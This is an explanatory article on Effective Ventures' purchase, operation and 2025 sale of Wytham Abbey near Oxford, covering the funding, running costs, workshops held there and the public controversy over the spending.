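# Wytham Abbey: the Oxfordshire manor bought and sold by Effective Ventures

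## How the house was bought and who paid for it

Wytham Abbey is a historic manor house three miles from Oxford. The British charity Effective Ventures (EV) bought it in April 2022 for just under £15 million, mostly with money from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. EV ran it as a venue for workshops, many on threats to humanity's survival. The purchase drew public criticism from December 2022. EV closed the venue in spring 2024. It completed the sale of the house in November 2025 for £6 million, according to an update to its *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*.

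Historic England, in *Wytham Abbey and attached wall*, dates the oldest parts of the house to the late fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and lists it at Grade I, the highest level of legal protection for an English building. Sir Richard Harcourt bought the manor house in 1459. It passed to the Norreys family and then to the Berties, later Earls of Abingdon. Owners began to call it Wytham Abbey only around 1809, and the architect Thomas Cundy remodelled it for the fifth Earl in 1809–10. By the late twentieth century it held flats. When EV put the house up for sale, the estate agent Savills advertised it on Rightmove as 27,292 square feet, with 27 bedrooms, 18 bathrooms and about 23 acres of gardens, woodland and parkland.

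### The movement, the charity and the funders

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some concentrate on global poverty or the welfare of farmed animals. Others concentrate on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from sources such as engineered pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence. The gravest of these are existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. People who give great weight to that future call themselves longtermists, and EV bought the house mainly for their work.

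EV is an umbrella charity. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2022 covers many projects, most of them run jointly with an American sister charity. The projects include 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge donations; GovAI, which studies the governance of AI; and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online discussion site, the EA Forum. The British charity's income rose from £18.6 million to £55.7 million in one year, and the money for Wytham Abbey was about 30% of the new total.

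Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away money that comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 and 2022, the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also promised large sums to many of the same causes, until the exchange collapsed and both filed for bankruptcy protection in November 2022.

Some people later assumed that FTX had bought the house, because EV had taken FTX money for other purposes. EV told Civil Society News that no money from FTX or its affiliates went into the purchase (*£15m Oxford property purchase not funded by failed crypto platform, says charity*, 2023). The charity's accounts are consistent with this: the FTX Foundation gave the British charity £1,478,708 in the year of the purchase, less than a tenth of the price of the house. FTX did have an indirect influence. Alexander Berger,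 co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, later wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made resources look more abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the minimum good per pound it required from a grant.

### From idea to purchase

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training and one of EV's trustees, developed the idea for the project and raised the money himself. He had attended workshops at specialist research venues, thought them unusually productive, and wanted a similar venue near Oxford. Open Philanthropy committed its funding in November 2021.

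Cotton-Barratt then needed an organisation to own the building, so he asked the rest of EV's board for fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives money, holds assets and employs staff for a project that other people have conceived and funded. He would direct the grant to EV, which would buy the house and hire the people to run it. The board agreed, and the purchase completed on 1 April 2022.

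When the charity bought the house, its legal name was still the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It renamed itself Effective Ventures Foundation four and a half months later, on 17 August 2022. It had taken the CEA name years earlier as a background label for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. One of its projects later began using the same name in public, and by 2022 nearly everyone who spoke of "CEA" meant that project, which ran the conferences and the forum. Anyone who looked up the purchase could therefore conclude that the movement's best-known organisation had spent £15 million on a manor.

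Cotton-Barratt called that conclusion misleading for two reasons. No staff at the organisation people know as CEA took part in the decision, and EV never weighed the house against other uses of £15 million, because the grant its board had agreed to accept was for this purpose alone. He thought the project would probably have gone ahead through another legal entity if EV had refused, and that once EV had the money, buying the house only fulfilled an obligation to the donor.

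The point about CEA's staff is sound. The argument that the money was earmarked holds up to 1 April 2022 but is weaker after that. Charities keep restricted funds, which they may spend only as the donor has specified, separate from unrestricted funds. When the purchase completed, Effective Ventures Foundation treated the donor's wishes as met and transferred £14,976,340, the amount it had paid, from restricted to unrestricted funds. It set the sum aside there as a "designated" fund, a label that trustees choose and can remove. From then on, no restriction in the accounts required EV to keep the house, and keeping it was the board's choice, subject to what EV had agreed with Open Philanthropy about a sale.

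### The grants and their stated purpose

Open Philanthropy reported two grants to EV totalling £17.3 million, or about $23.2 million, for the "purchase, renovation, and operation" of the house. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, recorded the same two grants in *Effective Ventures Foundation*, dating the award to December 2021 and giving a slightly higher total of £17,324,697. It updated that figure in October 2024, sixteen months after Open Philanthropy last revised its own. Cotton-Barratt and his wife also committed to paying a small part of the costs, which Open Philanthropy took as a sign that he had "skin in the game".

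The grants exceeded the price of the house by about £2.35 million, which was for fitting it out and running it. By 30 June 2022, EV had recorded £17,000,000 of income for the project. It had put £14,976,340 into the building, spent £373,023 on other costs and had £1,650,637 left.

Open Philanthropy placed the grants in its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", while Good Ventures used nearly the same sentence but named the effective altruism community. The difference probably reflects a change of label more than a disagreement, since the programme that made the grants was called Longtermist EA Community Growth, which covers both. The description still affects how to judge the purchase, because it changes what the house is compared with. Other research venues are a natural comparison for a conference centre for researchers on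 pandemics and AI, and both funders cited venues supported by the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations as the model. If the house is seen as a country house for the effective altruism community, people are more likely to compare the purchase with what that community tells others to do with their money.

Claire Zabel, who investigated the request for Open Philanthropy, later said that her side had thought of the house mainly as a resource for the field of existential risk. She said they had not thought enough about how the house would look when sponsored by a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism.

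### Three country houses

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues wanted to be close to Oxford because the researchers they hoped to serve worked there. Prices did not drop much further out until the journey from Oxford and London became considerably longer. They looked at many properties online and visited the three they found for sale with more than twenty bedrooms within about fifty minutes of Oxford. All three were country houses, which English owners often convert into event venues.

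The two alternatives cost about £6 million and £9 million. Each had roughly 20,000 square feet but only one large room, which could hold perhaps forty people at most, so guests at a residential workshop would have had to eat and meet in the same room. An extension might have solved the problem, but planning consent was uncertain. Both houses also needed substantial work before they could open. Cotton-Barratt expected this to cost millions and probably take years, and he pointed out that an owner may not recover such spending on resale, because the next buyer may want something different.

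Wytham Abbey had about 27,000 square feet, several common rooms that could each hold more than forty people, and a more accessible location. Civil Society News reported that Savills had put it on the market for £15 million in 2021, and Effective Ventures paid almost exactly that.

These are sensible reasons for choosing a venue, but they do not show whether Wytham was the cheapest option. It cost about £550 per square foot, compared with roughly £450 for the £9 million house and £300 for the £6 million one. Renovation would have had to cost about £6 million at the first house or £9 million at the second to bring the total up to Wytham's price. Cotton-Barratt's most exact estimate of the renovation cost was "running into the millions". For the extra money, EV mostly saved time and got larger rooms, and the value of both depended on how many good events would be held there.

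Wytham Abbey's lawful use was residential, and Effective Ventures did not get planning permission to use part of it as a research and conference facility until July 2023, fifteen months after the purchase.

### Why Open Philanthropy said yes

Zabel ran the programme that made the grants and also sat on EV's board. By her account, Open Philanthropy believed in November 2021 that the field of existential risk had a "funding overhang", meaning more money than good projects to spend it on, and was looking for ways to spend more. It was also short of grantmakers. So it experimented with giving some influence over spending to experienced people outside its staff who shared its aims but had somewhat different ideas. It would lean towards approving their requests when they were ready to go.

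Her team usually judged grants by how many promising people they would lead, per dollar, to devote their careers to the problems that longtermists care about. The team had evidence that residential workshops and conferences did this well, and it already supported projects that together ran dozens of events a year, so funding a permanent venue seemed reasonable.

The policy of defaulting to yes applied especially to requests that did not need enormous sums, so a request for £17 million seems a poor fit. Zabel replied that a house is a durable asset that EV could resell, so the real cost was only the money EV would not recover. Her team put that in the low millions of dollars, and at that figure the grant was consistent with the experiment. The estimate of resale value therefore allowed a large purchase to go through under a policy designed for smaller ones.

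Open Philanthropy's staff had doubts at the time. They debated the amount and the structure of the funding among themselves, and they told Cotton-Barratt that they were unsure. Zabel later listed what had worried them:

- Cotton-Barratt was driving the project but did not want to be the main person overseeing the property and its events in the following years.
- Refurbishment and maintenance might take far more time and money than he forecast.
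- The process might be moving too fast, with too little investigation of the building's condition and value, and a better opportunity might come up later.
- Nobody had pinned down how many events the house would host, of what kinds, or how many of them it would suit.

These doubts were reasonable. In 2024, Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in the comments on the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that he had underestimated staffing and maintenance costs. Zabel said that if she were considering a similar grant again, she would want a more detailed model of the financial cost, including resale, and firmer predictions of how much people would use the venue. This suggests the 2021 estimate was fairly rough.

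The main protection against all this was an understanding about selling the building. Open Philanthropy told Cotton-Barratt that it would check how much the venue was used and would want to discuss selling if things went badly. Berger described the understanding more firmly, saying that Open Philanthropy had agreed with EV in advance that it would ask for a sale if the venue did not prove cost-effective enough. EV would keep the proceeds as general funding, which would replace some of the grants that Open Philanthropy and others would otherwise have made to it. Open Philanthropy therefore had a stake in the sale price even though EV held the title, since a good price would save it money on later grants, while a bad one would leave EV with a shortfall that someone would have to cover.

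### The cost of a house that can be resold

The reasoning about resale comes down to a short sum:

net cost = price paid − resale price + running costs − rent saved

"Rent saved" means the fees that event organisers would have paid elsewhere. It counts only events that would have taken place anyway. An event that happened only because the house was available saves no rent, so any benefit has to come from the event itself.

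Open Philanthropy has not published its own calculation, so the figures below are illustrative. They use the price EV paid and assume that renovation and running costs used up the remaining £2.35 million of the grants. They also assume that twenty events each saved £50,000 in rent by using the house. That rent is within the $30,000 to $100,000 range that Zabel said was common for venues near the movement's main centres.

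| £ million | Resale 10% below purchase | Resale 50% below purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 14.98 | 14.98 |
| Resale price | 13.48 | 7.49 |
| Loss on the building | 1.50 | 7.49 |
| Renovation and running costs | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Rent saved | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Net cost** | **2.85** | **8.84** |

If the price falls by 10 per cent, the net cost is about $3.8 million at the exchange rate of the grants, which matches Zabel's "low millions". A 50 per cent fall raises it to nearly $12 million, which is too high to fit that description. The venue's performance is the same in both columns. Each further 10 per cent off the resale price adds £1.5 million to the cost, as much as the rent on thirty events, so a busy, well-run venue could do little to make up for a poor sale.

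The sum also omits the opportunity cost of capital, what the money tied up in the building could have earned or achieved elsewhere. At an assumed annual return of 5 per cent, that is about £750,000 a year, and two years of it would equal the whole loss on the building shown in the first column.

Zabel said that a financial loss would not have surprised her team, but that "losing most of the investment seemed unlikely". That judgement depended on the market for a very large listed house, which has few buyers, so a seller may wait a long time. It also assumed that EV could afford to wait. EV would be asked to sell when the venue was disappointing or money had become scarce, and in either case it would have reason to accept a low offer, because an empty house still needs heating, insurance and repairs. EV finally accepted £6 million, 60 per cent less than it had paid.

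## What the venue was for, what it hosted and what it cost to run

### The case for a permanent venue

During his doctorate, Cotton-Barratt went to workshops at Oberwolfach, a mathematics research centre funded by the German government, and thought they were the best he attended. He later went to a workshop at the Brocher Foundation on ethical questions in measuring the global burden of disease, and found it extremely productive. Centres like these, including the Rockefeller Foundation's at Bellagio, provide rooms, meals and quiet, and visiting researchers run the discussions.

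He thought these workshops went well because people came to explore new ideas and were under less pressure to show off results. Researchers could hold them in a hired hotel, but somebody would have to find the hotel, arrange the food and deal with any problems, and the people best placed to lead a workshop would rather spend that time on its subject. A venue with its own staff does this work for them, so some workshops take place that nobody would otherwise have organised. This was his main argument for the house, and saving money on rent came second. He wanted events to start from open questions about what is most important to do in the world, and he saw "effective altruism" and "averting existential risk" as tentative answers to those questions.

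His evidence was his own experience and what researchers in other fields had told him. It is reasonable evidence that specialist venues produce good workshops, but weaker evidence that a shortage of venues was holding back good workshops near Oxford. Oberwolfach serves a large, old discipline with many more potential organisers than the study of existential risk.

Zabel was thinking mainly of careers. Her team's evidence that events could change them came partly from a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work. Many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them, particularly events where newcomers met experienced people who worked in the field full-time. The survey probably overstates the influence of events somewhat, since people put off by a retreat were less likely to be in the sample. It also supports holding events in general but not necessarily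 buying a venue, since Open Philanthropy could have kept holding them in rented rooms.

Her reasons for owning a building were more practical:

- The number of events was growing fast, and suitable venues booked up far in advance, which made it hard to hold one at short notice.
- Organisers sometimes discovered a problem with a rented venue only after the event had begun, and a few had to move everyone halfway through.
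- Each new venue cost staff time, because they had to learn the layout, find local suppliers and carry equipment in and out.
- Rents near the movement's main centres were high, though short student events cost only about $10,000. Large conferences cost much more than the usual $30,000 to $100,000.
- Cheaper places further away had trouble attracting busy professionals and took up more of the organisers' time in travel.

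A single well-run house near Oxford would reduce most of these costs. But Cotton-Barratt and Zabel, his funder, were hoping for somewhat different events. If specialists spent four days on a hard problem and advanced their research, the workshop could succeed by Cotton-Barratt's standard but count for little by Zabel's if it changed no one's career. A retreat that introduces students to the field may change careers without advancing research.

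Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues forecast that, for events that would have happened anyway, the house would be somewhere between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending" compared with renting. The result depended heavily on how much the house was used, and he said they could not get good data on that before trying it.

### What took place there

Workshop organisers chose the subject and the guests, and the house staff handled food and logistics. EV was not yet taking public applications when the purchase became a public controversy in December 2022. Cotton-Barratt had meant to announce the project once it was ready to accept them. EV built up the operation over the following months. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* lists the hiring of a project manager, a house manager, a chef and an events worker, a new website, and a network of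 advisers that the project drew on.

Events generally used the house rent-free. In 2023–24, GovAI and Longview (another EV project, which advises philanthropists) transferred a total of £13,500 towards running it, just over 1 per cent of the year's costs.

Wytham Abbey hosted about 30 workshops and conferences in the year to June 2023, by EV's count. EV aimed for about 40 the next year but held about 20, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. The early closure explains only part of the shortfall. The venue had funds to operate until the end of April 2024, ten months into the financial year, and at a rate of 40 a year it would have hosted about 33 events by then.

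The Guardian wrote that the house had hosted "only a handful of workshops". EV's figures add up to about 50 in two years. These are round numbers, and EV gave no list of events, but they would have to be about ten times too high for "a handful" to be right. Few of the workshops left a public trace, so the phrase is closer to the truth if only those are counted.

One of those was a workshop on "pluralisms" in the study of existential risk, held from 11 to 14 May 2023. Its hosts were Gideon Futerman, SJ Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the Centre's *Pluralisms in Existential Risk Studies*, the programme included the reliability of evidence in the field, the stories people tell about existential risk, and practical ways to organise a field whose members disagree. Some participants then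 wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which called for more diverse methods and perspectives and acknowledged that the field had not yet achieved this. Futerman (2023) posted a copy online on 16 August, the day after its release. The workshop came close to what Cotton-Barratt had described, since the participants were there to question the field's assumptions.

The Guardian also named "AI Fables", a writing retreat in September 2023 for fiction about the difficulties of making artificial intelligence safe. Participants wrote roughly 21 short stories and scripts, according to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*, and the organisers planned an anthology. Alongside the retreat, the organisers ran a public contest that drew between 33 and 40 entries and offered some authors the chance of a place at the retreat. First prize went to Richard Ngo's "The King and the Golem",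 a story about trust. The prize-winning stories were contest entries, so they should not be credited to the venue.

Other events were closer to technical research. One workshop covered goal-directed agency and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In 2023 a research group called ACS held a private retreat to bring alignment researchers together with specialists in active inference, a theory that living things perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. One of the organisers later wrote that the retreat had attracted some of the best people from both sides, that it had been valuable for the kind of alignment research he cared about, and that the Oxford location had helped. He was judging his own event, and he disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded an organisation he led. Still, the main effect of such a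 retreat may be on what the researchers work on afterwards, which outsiders can hardly observe.

It is also hard to tell which of these events needed the house. Two established university institutes backed the pluralism workshop and could perhaps have found rooms in Oxford or Cambridge. A writers' retreat or a private meeting of two small research communities might have had more trouble finding a venue. Cotton-Barratt later wrote that some of the project's biggest benefits may have come from events that would not otherwise have happened, but that this was hard to quantify. He felt good about many of the events and great about several, though somewhat fewer were really excellent than he had hoped.

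### Running costs

EV spent £1,993,631 on the house in the year to June 2023, far more than in either of the other financial years in which it ran the venue. As well as events, the money paid for repairs to the electrical, heating, drainage and fire safety systems and for applying for planning permission. EV did not publish a separate figure for the Wytham repairs. Across the whole charity, the repairs and maintenance included in support costs fell from £655,705 that year to £281,696 the next, which is consistent with much of the work being a one-off.

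In 2023–24 the project spent £964,251 from its restricted fund. A further £151,062 came out of the designated fund for the building and is almost certainly depreciation, an accounting charge for the gradual wearing-out of an asset. Effective Ventures (EV) wrote off its freehold property over 100 years, and 1 per cent of the purchase price is £149,763, close to that sum. Depreciation involves no payment, so the £964,251 is the better guide to the cost of keeping the venue open. The figure for 2022–23 probably includes a similar charge, because EV took all of that year's spending from the designated fund.

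EV's costs beyond the price of the house came to about £3.3 million, including the £373,023 it had spent by June 2022 but not the £151,062. The original grants had provided about £2.35 million for renovation and running costs, so EV overspent by more than £800,000, even after subtracting a probable £150,000 of depreciation for 2022–23. It covered the overspend from about £1.2 million of further income that it recorded for the project over the two years. These figures support Open Philanthropy's early doubts about the cost of refurbishment and maintenance.

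In its 2023 accounts, EV said it planned to seek conservation grants to repair the roof and maintain other historic parts of the building, and that it still wanted to improve the heating. The lower spending of 2023–24 is therefore not typical of what the house would have cost in a normal year, which would have included some of this work.

### The cost of each workshop

EV did not publish a cost per workshop, so the table estimates it roughly by dividing EV's reported spending by the approximate number of events. The last two rows add a charge for the £14.98 million tied up in the building, again assuming a return of 5 per cent a year.

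| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops and conferences | about 30 | about 20 |
| Main spending per event | £66,000 | £48,000 |
| With the £151,062 from the designated fund | – | £56,000 |
| Charge for capital per event | £25,000 | £37,000 |
| **Total per event** | **£91,000** | **£93,000** |

Zabel's usual range of rents was about £22,000 to £75,000 at the grants' exchange rate. The house's running costs in 2023–24 were £48,000 per event, in the middle of that range. Adding depreciation brings them to £56,000, still well within it. Adding the charge for capital takes the total above the range in both years. Whether Wytham looks ordinary or expensive therefore depends mostly on whether one counts the capital tied up in it, as one should.

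Five per cent may be a little high for a charity that keeps its reserves in the bank. Effective Ventures reported £967,998 of investment income in 2023–24, about 3.7 per cent of the average of its opening and closing cash balances. At that rate, the charge for capital would be about £28,000 per workshop and the total about £84,000, still above the range.

The comparison is unfair to the house in some ways. Its costs included a chef and events staff, whom organisers renting a venue elsewhere might have to pay for separately. They probably also included a share of EV's central overheads, which EV allocated among its projects. Some of the 2023–24 spending must also have gone on winding down the project and looking after the empty building in May and June. However, the figures exclude the fall in the house's value.

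The size and length of the events matter at least as much, and EV reported neither. If 25 people stayed for three nights, £48,000 comes to about £640 per person per night, which would pay for a very good hotel. If 40 people stayed for five nights, it comes to about £240, an ordinary price for full board and meeting rooms near Oxford.

If each of the 20 workshops in 2023–24 would otherwise have paid £50,000 in rent, the house saved organisers £1 million, slightly more than the £964,251 it cost to run. Adding the 5 per cent charge for capital raises the cost to about £1.71 million, making the house about £700,000 a year more expensive than renting. On this rough estimate, the house cost more than Cotton-Barratt's forecast of "mildly money-spending" suggested.

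The main argument for the house, however, was that it would make extra workshops possible. If 5 of the 20 workshops would not have happened without Wytham, only 15 saved rent, and the saving falls to £750,000. The remaining cost of about £960,000 would then be for the five extra workshops, at about £190,000 each, unless the setting also improved the other 15. A workshop that started a valuable line of research or led several people into important careers could be worth that much to a funder with Open Philanthropy's aims, but an ordinary good workshop probably would not be.

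More events would have greatly reduced the cost of each one, because most of the cost of a large house is the same whether it is full or empty. At 2023–24 spending, and including the cost of capital, Wytham needed about 34 events a year to match a rent of £50,000 per event, and somewhat more after counting extra food and staff. EV's target of 40 would probably have been enough.

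## The public controversy and the defences offered

### How the purchase became known

The purchase reached the press in August 2022, in a New Yorker profile of William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. In *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, Lewis-Kraus (2022) wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought "a palatial estate near Oxford" the year before, and that money was "increasingly being reinvested in the community itself". The remark drew little attention, and its date was slightly wrong, since EV completed the purchase in April 2022.

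On 4 December 2022 Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest critics, tweeted about the house. FTX had filed for bankruptcy protection 23 days earlier, and effective altruists were already having to explain their ties to its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Two days after the tweet, an EA Forum member started a thread asking why CEA had bought the house, saying the tweet had left them "shocked, angry and upset". Cotton-Barratt and Zabel both explained themselves at length in the thread. The member later wrote that they had judged too quickly and no longer held a strong view.

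Shakeel Hashim, who handled communications for CEA, had already confirmed the purchase in a forum comment correcting a suggestion that EV had bought the whole 2,500-acre Wytham estate. EV had bought the house and less than 1 per cent of the land. The thread's author wrongly took the correction as a hint that the price might have been well below £15 million.

As the story spread, people called Wytham Abbey a castle. Forum members objected that it was a manor house with no fortifications, and that Elizabeth I and Oliver Cromwell had visited it but never owned it. One compared the mistake to claiming that it had cost £80 million. Another replied that anyone reduced to debating the definition of a castle had already lost the argument about appearances. The photograph people shared reinforced the impression of a castle, but a commenter on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, a later post on the same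 forum, pointed out that the turreted building in it was All Saints Church, which is not part of the house.

### Better uses for the money

Effective altruists often say that a donor can save a life for about $5,000, for example by paying for malaria nets. At that rate, the money spent on the house would have saved about 4,000 people, and critics asked how a conference venue could do as much good.

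Cotton-Barratt's reply that the grant was for this purpose alone was hard to reconcile with his other argument, that the purchase was cheaper than it looked because EV still owned a valuable building. Commenters pointed out that the resale value mattered little unless EV was free to sell the house, in which case it had to justify keeping it.

EV was in fact able to sell, but the proceeds would replace later grants, so a sale would mostly have freed money for Open Philanthropy. This criticism therefore belongs with the funder. One defender said that Open Philanthropy could have met the needs of the main malaria-net charity for years and had chosen not to, so the house had not taken nets from anyone. That is probably true, but the criticism then applies to how Open Philanthropy divides its money between causes.

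Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thought the price was ordinary for academic work. He wrote that new university buildings cost about $800 per square foot, so replacing his own department's building would cost about $44 million. Wytham cost slightly less, at roughly $740 per square foot. This comparison shows that the price was normal for a research building, but effective altruists do not usually accept university spending as proof of good value.

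It is fairer to compare the purchase with other ways of reducing existential risk, which was the funder's aim. One critic, a researcher, estimated that £15 million invested in the stock market would pay for five full-time researchers in perpetuity, and argued that they would achieve far more than any number of conferences. Ben Millwood, another forum member, replied that the field was held back by a shortage of suitable candidates and people able to mentor them, not by a lack of money for salaries. His reply was plausible in November 2021, when Open Philanthropy was looking for ways to spend more, but much weaker a year later, when FTX's promised money had vanished and EV still had a house it could sell.

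### The missing figures

Cotton-Barratt gave the prices and sizes of the houses he had considered, but no forecast of events, running costs or savings. An early commenter complained that he could have written almost the same defence if the house had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. A commenter on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* objected that £150,000 would have been an astonishing bargain for such a venue and £150 million a swindle. But that objection only shows that EV paid a sensible market price. Whether the house was worth buying at that price depends on how much people would use it and what they would otherwise have paid.

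Some defenders thought that the benefits were hard to measure. Miller had been to about 70 academic conferences and believed that beautiful, old and unusual venues made people think more seriously and creatively. He suggested that a building begun in 1480 might encourage people to think across centuries. Critics replied that every charity with heart-warming but weak results could say something similar, and that effective altruism had begun as a rejection of such reasoning. The critics had the stronger argument, because EV could have published its expected costs even if nobody could quantify inspiration.

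Other forum members tried to supply the numbers themselves. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, found that a conference centre in Jesus College, Cambridge, charged from £205 per person for 24 hours. He estimated that a three-day event for 100 people would cost about £60,000, so 50 such events a year would cost £3 million and the house would pay for itself in five years. But Wytham had only 27 bedrooms, and its common rooms suited groups of a little over 40. At the same rate, three days for 40 people would cost about £25,000.

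Jan Kulveit, who had run events in Oxford, used a college price list for 2020 to estimate that bedrooms, meals and lecture rooms would cost about £4,500 a day for 30 people, or £6,000 for 40. At that rate, a four-day workshop for 40 would cost £24,000, almost the same as the Cambridge figure. He warned that organisers often need extra days to set up and clear away, which can add 20 to 40 per cent, and that the good venues may be full a year ahead.

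These prices are near the bottom of Zabel's usual range of rents, so they make the house look worse value than mid-range rents would. Twenty workshops at £24,000 each would have cost £480,000 including food, about half of what EV spent on running Wytham in 2023–24. Adding 40 per cent for extra days raises the total to £672,000, still well below the cost of the house. The comparison assumes that colleges had rooms free at the right times, which they often do not during term, and it leaves out any workshops that happened only because Wytham existed. Still, two people broadly sympathetic to the purchase had found prices that undermine the claim that it might save money, and EV could have made the same check before buying.

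### Eight months without an announcement

EV had owned the house for eight months when the thread began. On 2 August 2022, it had already publicly posted two sentences describing Wytham Abbey as a project under development that would, "all being well", become a workshop venue. They did not include the price or the funder's name.

Cotton-Barratt said he had waited because he disliked creating hype. Several people who liked the rest of his explanation rejected this part. One argued that a large organisation should explain its big decisions before critics find them, because chance largely determines which decisions critics notice.

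The defenders mainly worried that writing public justifications would take staff time away from other work, and a quarterly report might still have come out too late to forestall a hostile tweet. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety group, counted 44 Open Philanthropy grants of at least $10 million and asked how many of them the forum had debated beforehand. Aaron Gertler, another forum member, expected that Torres would have written the same tweets whatever EV had published, and that an announcement would only have made them appear sooner.

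These are good arguments against asking the forum's permission for each purchase, but few critics wanted that. Most wanted an explanation soon after the decision. Open Philanthropy already aimed to publish each grant within three months of the first payment. EV completed the purchase on 1 April, so a grant page should have appeared by the summer. Zabel said it was stuck in a backlog. A short page with the amount and the reasons would have created no hype, and EV's supporters could have cited it in December.

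### Zabel's two roles

Zabel joined EV's board in July 2019 and was still a trustee when she investigated the Wytham request for Open Philanthropy. She had a duty to the charity asking for the money while she was advising the funder on whether to give it. Jack Lewars, of the charity One for the World, said he was "astounded". In twelve years of charity work he had submitted at least 200 funding bids and won money from at least 50 grantmakers, and had never come across such an arrangement. He assumed everyone had acted in good faith, but thought Open Philanthropy could easily have given the case to someone else.

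Zabel confirmed that she had held both roles. She said that large funders commonly sit on the boards of organisations they support, that the leaders of both organisations knew, and that EV did not pay her. She had joined the board partly because she expected each role to help her in the other, including when she investigated grants to EV. Defenders compared her to an investor who takes a seat on a start-up's board to watch over the money. On this view, what she learned at EV made her a better judge of its grant requests, and a separate investigator would have had to rely more on what EV chose to submit.

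A forum member named Jason offered a more careful defence. He thought Zabel had a conflict of interest, but a mild one, because she had nothing personal to gain. In his view, she owed her duty of impartial advice to Open Philanthropy, which could therefore knowingly accept the conflict in exchange for her inside knowledge. But he also thought that a grant this large required the ultimate donor to know about her dual role, and that Open Philanthropy should have disclosed it from the start. A commenter on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* claimed that Moskovitz learned where the money had come from only after the row began, while another suggested that someone might have told him and he had forgotten. This is hearsay, but if the first commenter is right, he cannot have approved the arrangement for this particular grant.

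Jason's argument covers the funder's interests but mostly leaves out EV's. EV was taking on a very old listed building with uncertain upkeep, so its board needed to consider refusing. Cotton-Barratt had proposed the project, and Zabel worked for the funder and so was badly placed to argue for turning down its £17 million. By one commenter's account, that left three other trustees to judge the project.

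There is no sign that Zabel profited or hid her role from colleagues. But several of her team's doubts about the house turned out to be important, and an investigator with no tie to EV might have insisted on answers. A second investigator would have cost Open Philanthropy very little compared with the grant.

### Appearances and self-interest

Many people suspected that effective altruists had talked themselves into buying something pleasant for themselves. The Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford's 'effective altruism' dream* asked whether EV would raise more from technology leaders over coffee in an office block or by wining and dining them at Wytham. The known events there were mainly for researchers and writers, so there is little evidence that EV used the house for fundraising.

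The house was also less comfortable than its appearance suggested. A guest at an early AI workshop described it in a comment on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* as "a big, empty, cold, stone box". Most of the furniture had gone, several wings were closed, and the guest rated the comfort as similar to a student hostel's. The guest also thought the house needed extensive repairs, which supports the complaint about value even as the lack of comfort weakens the accusation of luxury.

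Critics asked why EV had not bought something plainer. Some suggested an office building in a cheaper town such as Milton Keynes, and one would have accepted any venue of the same size within 30 kilometres of Oxford at half the price. Bensinger replied that suitable buildings are hard to find. MIRI had spent a year searching tens of thousands of American properties for a site and had given up. Cotton-Barratt's search was much narrower, because he wanted to stay close to Oxford.

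Cotton-Barratt admitted he had been "a little nervous" about how the purchase would look, but he thought it better to do what seemed good than what looked good. Forum users disagreed about this. Some critics wanted to weigh reputation like any other consequence. One argued that if bad publicity made a single billionaire even 0.1 per cent less likely to support the movement, that could outweigh everything the house saved. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that another billionaire might be drawn to people who ignored publicity and did what mattered. Such estimates are easily skewed by whichever example comes to mind, and people who want to be liked will tend to skew them towards caution. Bensinger added that constantly worrying about image makes a movement look manipulative.

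There was some evidence of damage. Eric Herboso reported that users of the movement's Reddit forum had repeatedly asked whether the charity evaluator GiveWell was involved in the purchase, because they would stop donating to it if so. GiveWell had no part in the purchase, and nobody measured how many people stopped donating.

One critic argued instead that people who control large sums risk becoming corrupt, or at least getting carried away and rationalising what they want. Outsiders know this, so their suspicion of a charity that buys a mansion is a reasonable response to a real risk, even if everyone involved is honest. This argument does not depend on predicting publicity, and it is more persuasive than the calculation about billionaires. It also implies a different remedy, because a charity can answer reasonable suspicion by publishing its figures and letting someone independent check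 them, but not by better public relations alone.

Kulveit thought the argument was "bikeshedding", which means debating a trivial matter at length because it is easy to understand, while giving little scrutiny to more important ones. He wrote that the movement was making far larger and harder decisions about AI, and that few people argued about those. He had an interest in the matter because he led an organisation that sponsored a similar venue near Prague. Others replied that how people handle small decisions is a clue to how they will handle large ones. That is reasonable, but a single purchase made when money was unusually plentiful is limited evidence.

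Zabel accepted part of the criticism. Open Philanthropy had discussed the grant's appearance with its communications staff, but mostly as it affected Open Philanthropy. She said it was a mistake not to have focused more on the effect on the wider movement, and she regretted it. She still thought a funder should rarely reject an otherwise solid grant because of how it looks, since that habit is hard to contain and can prevent a lot of good work.

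### The house as an investment

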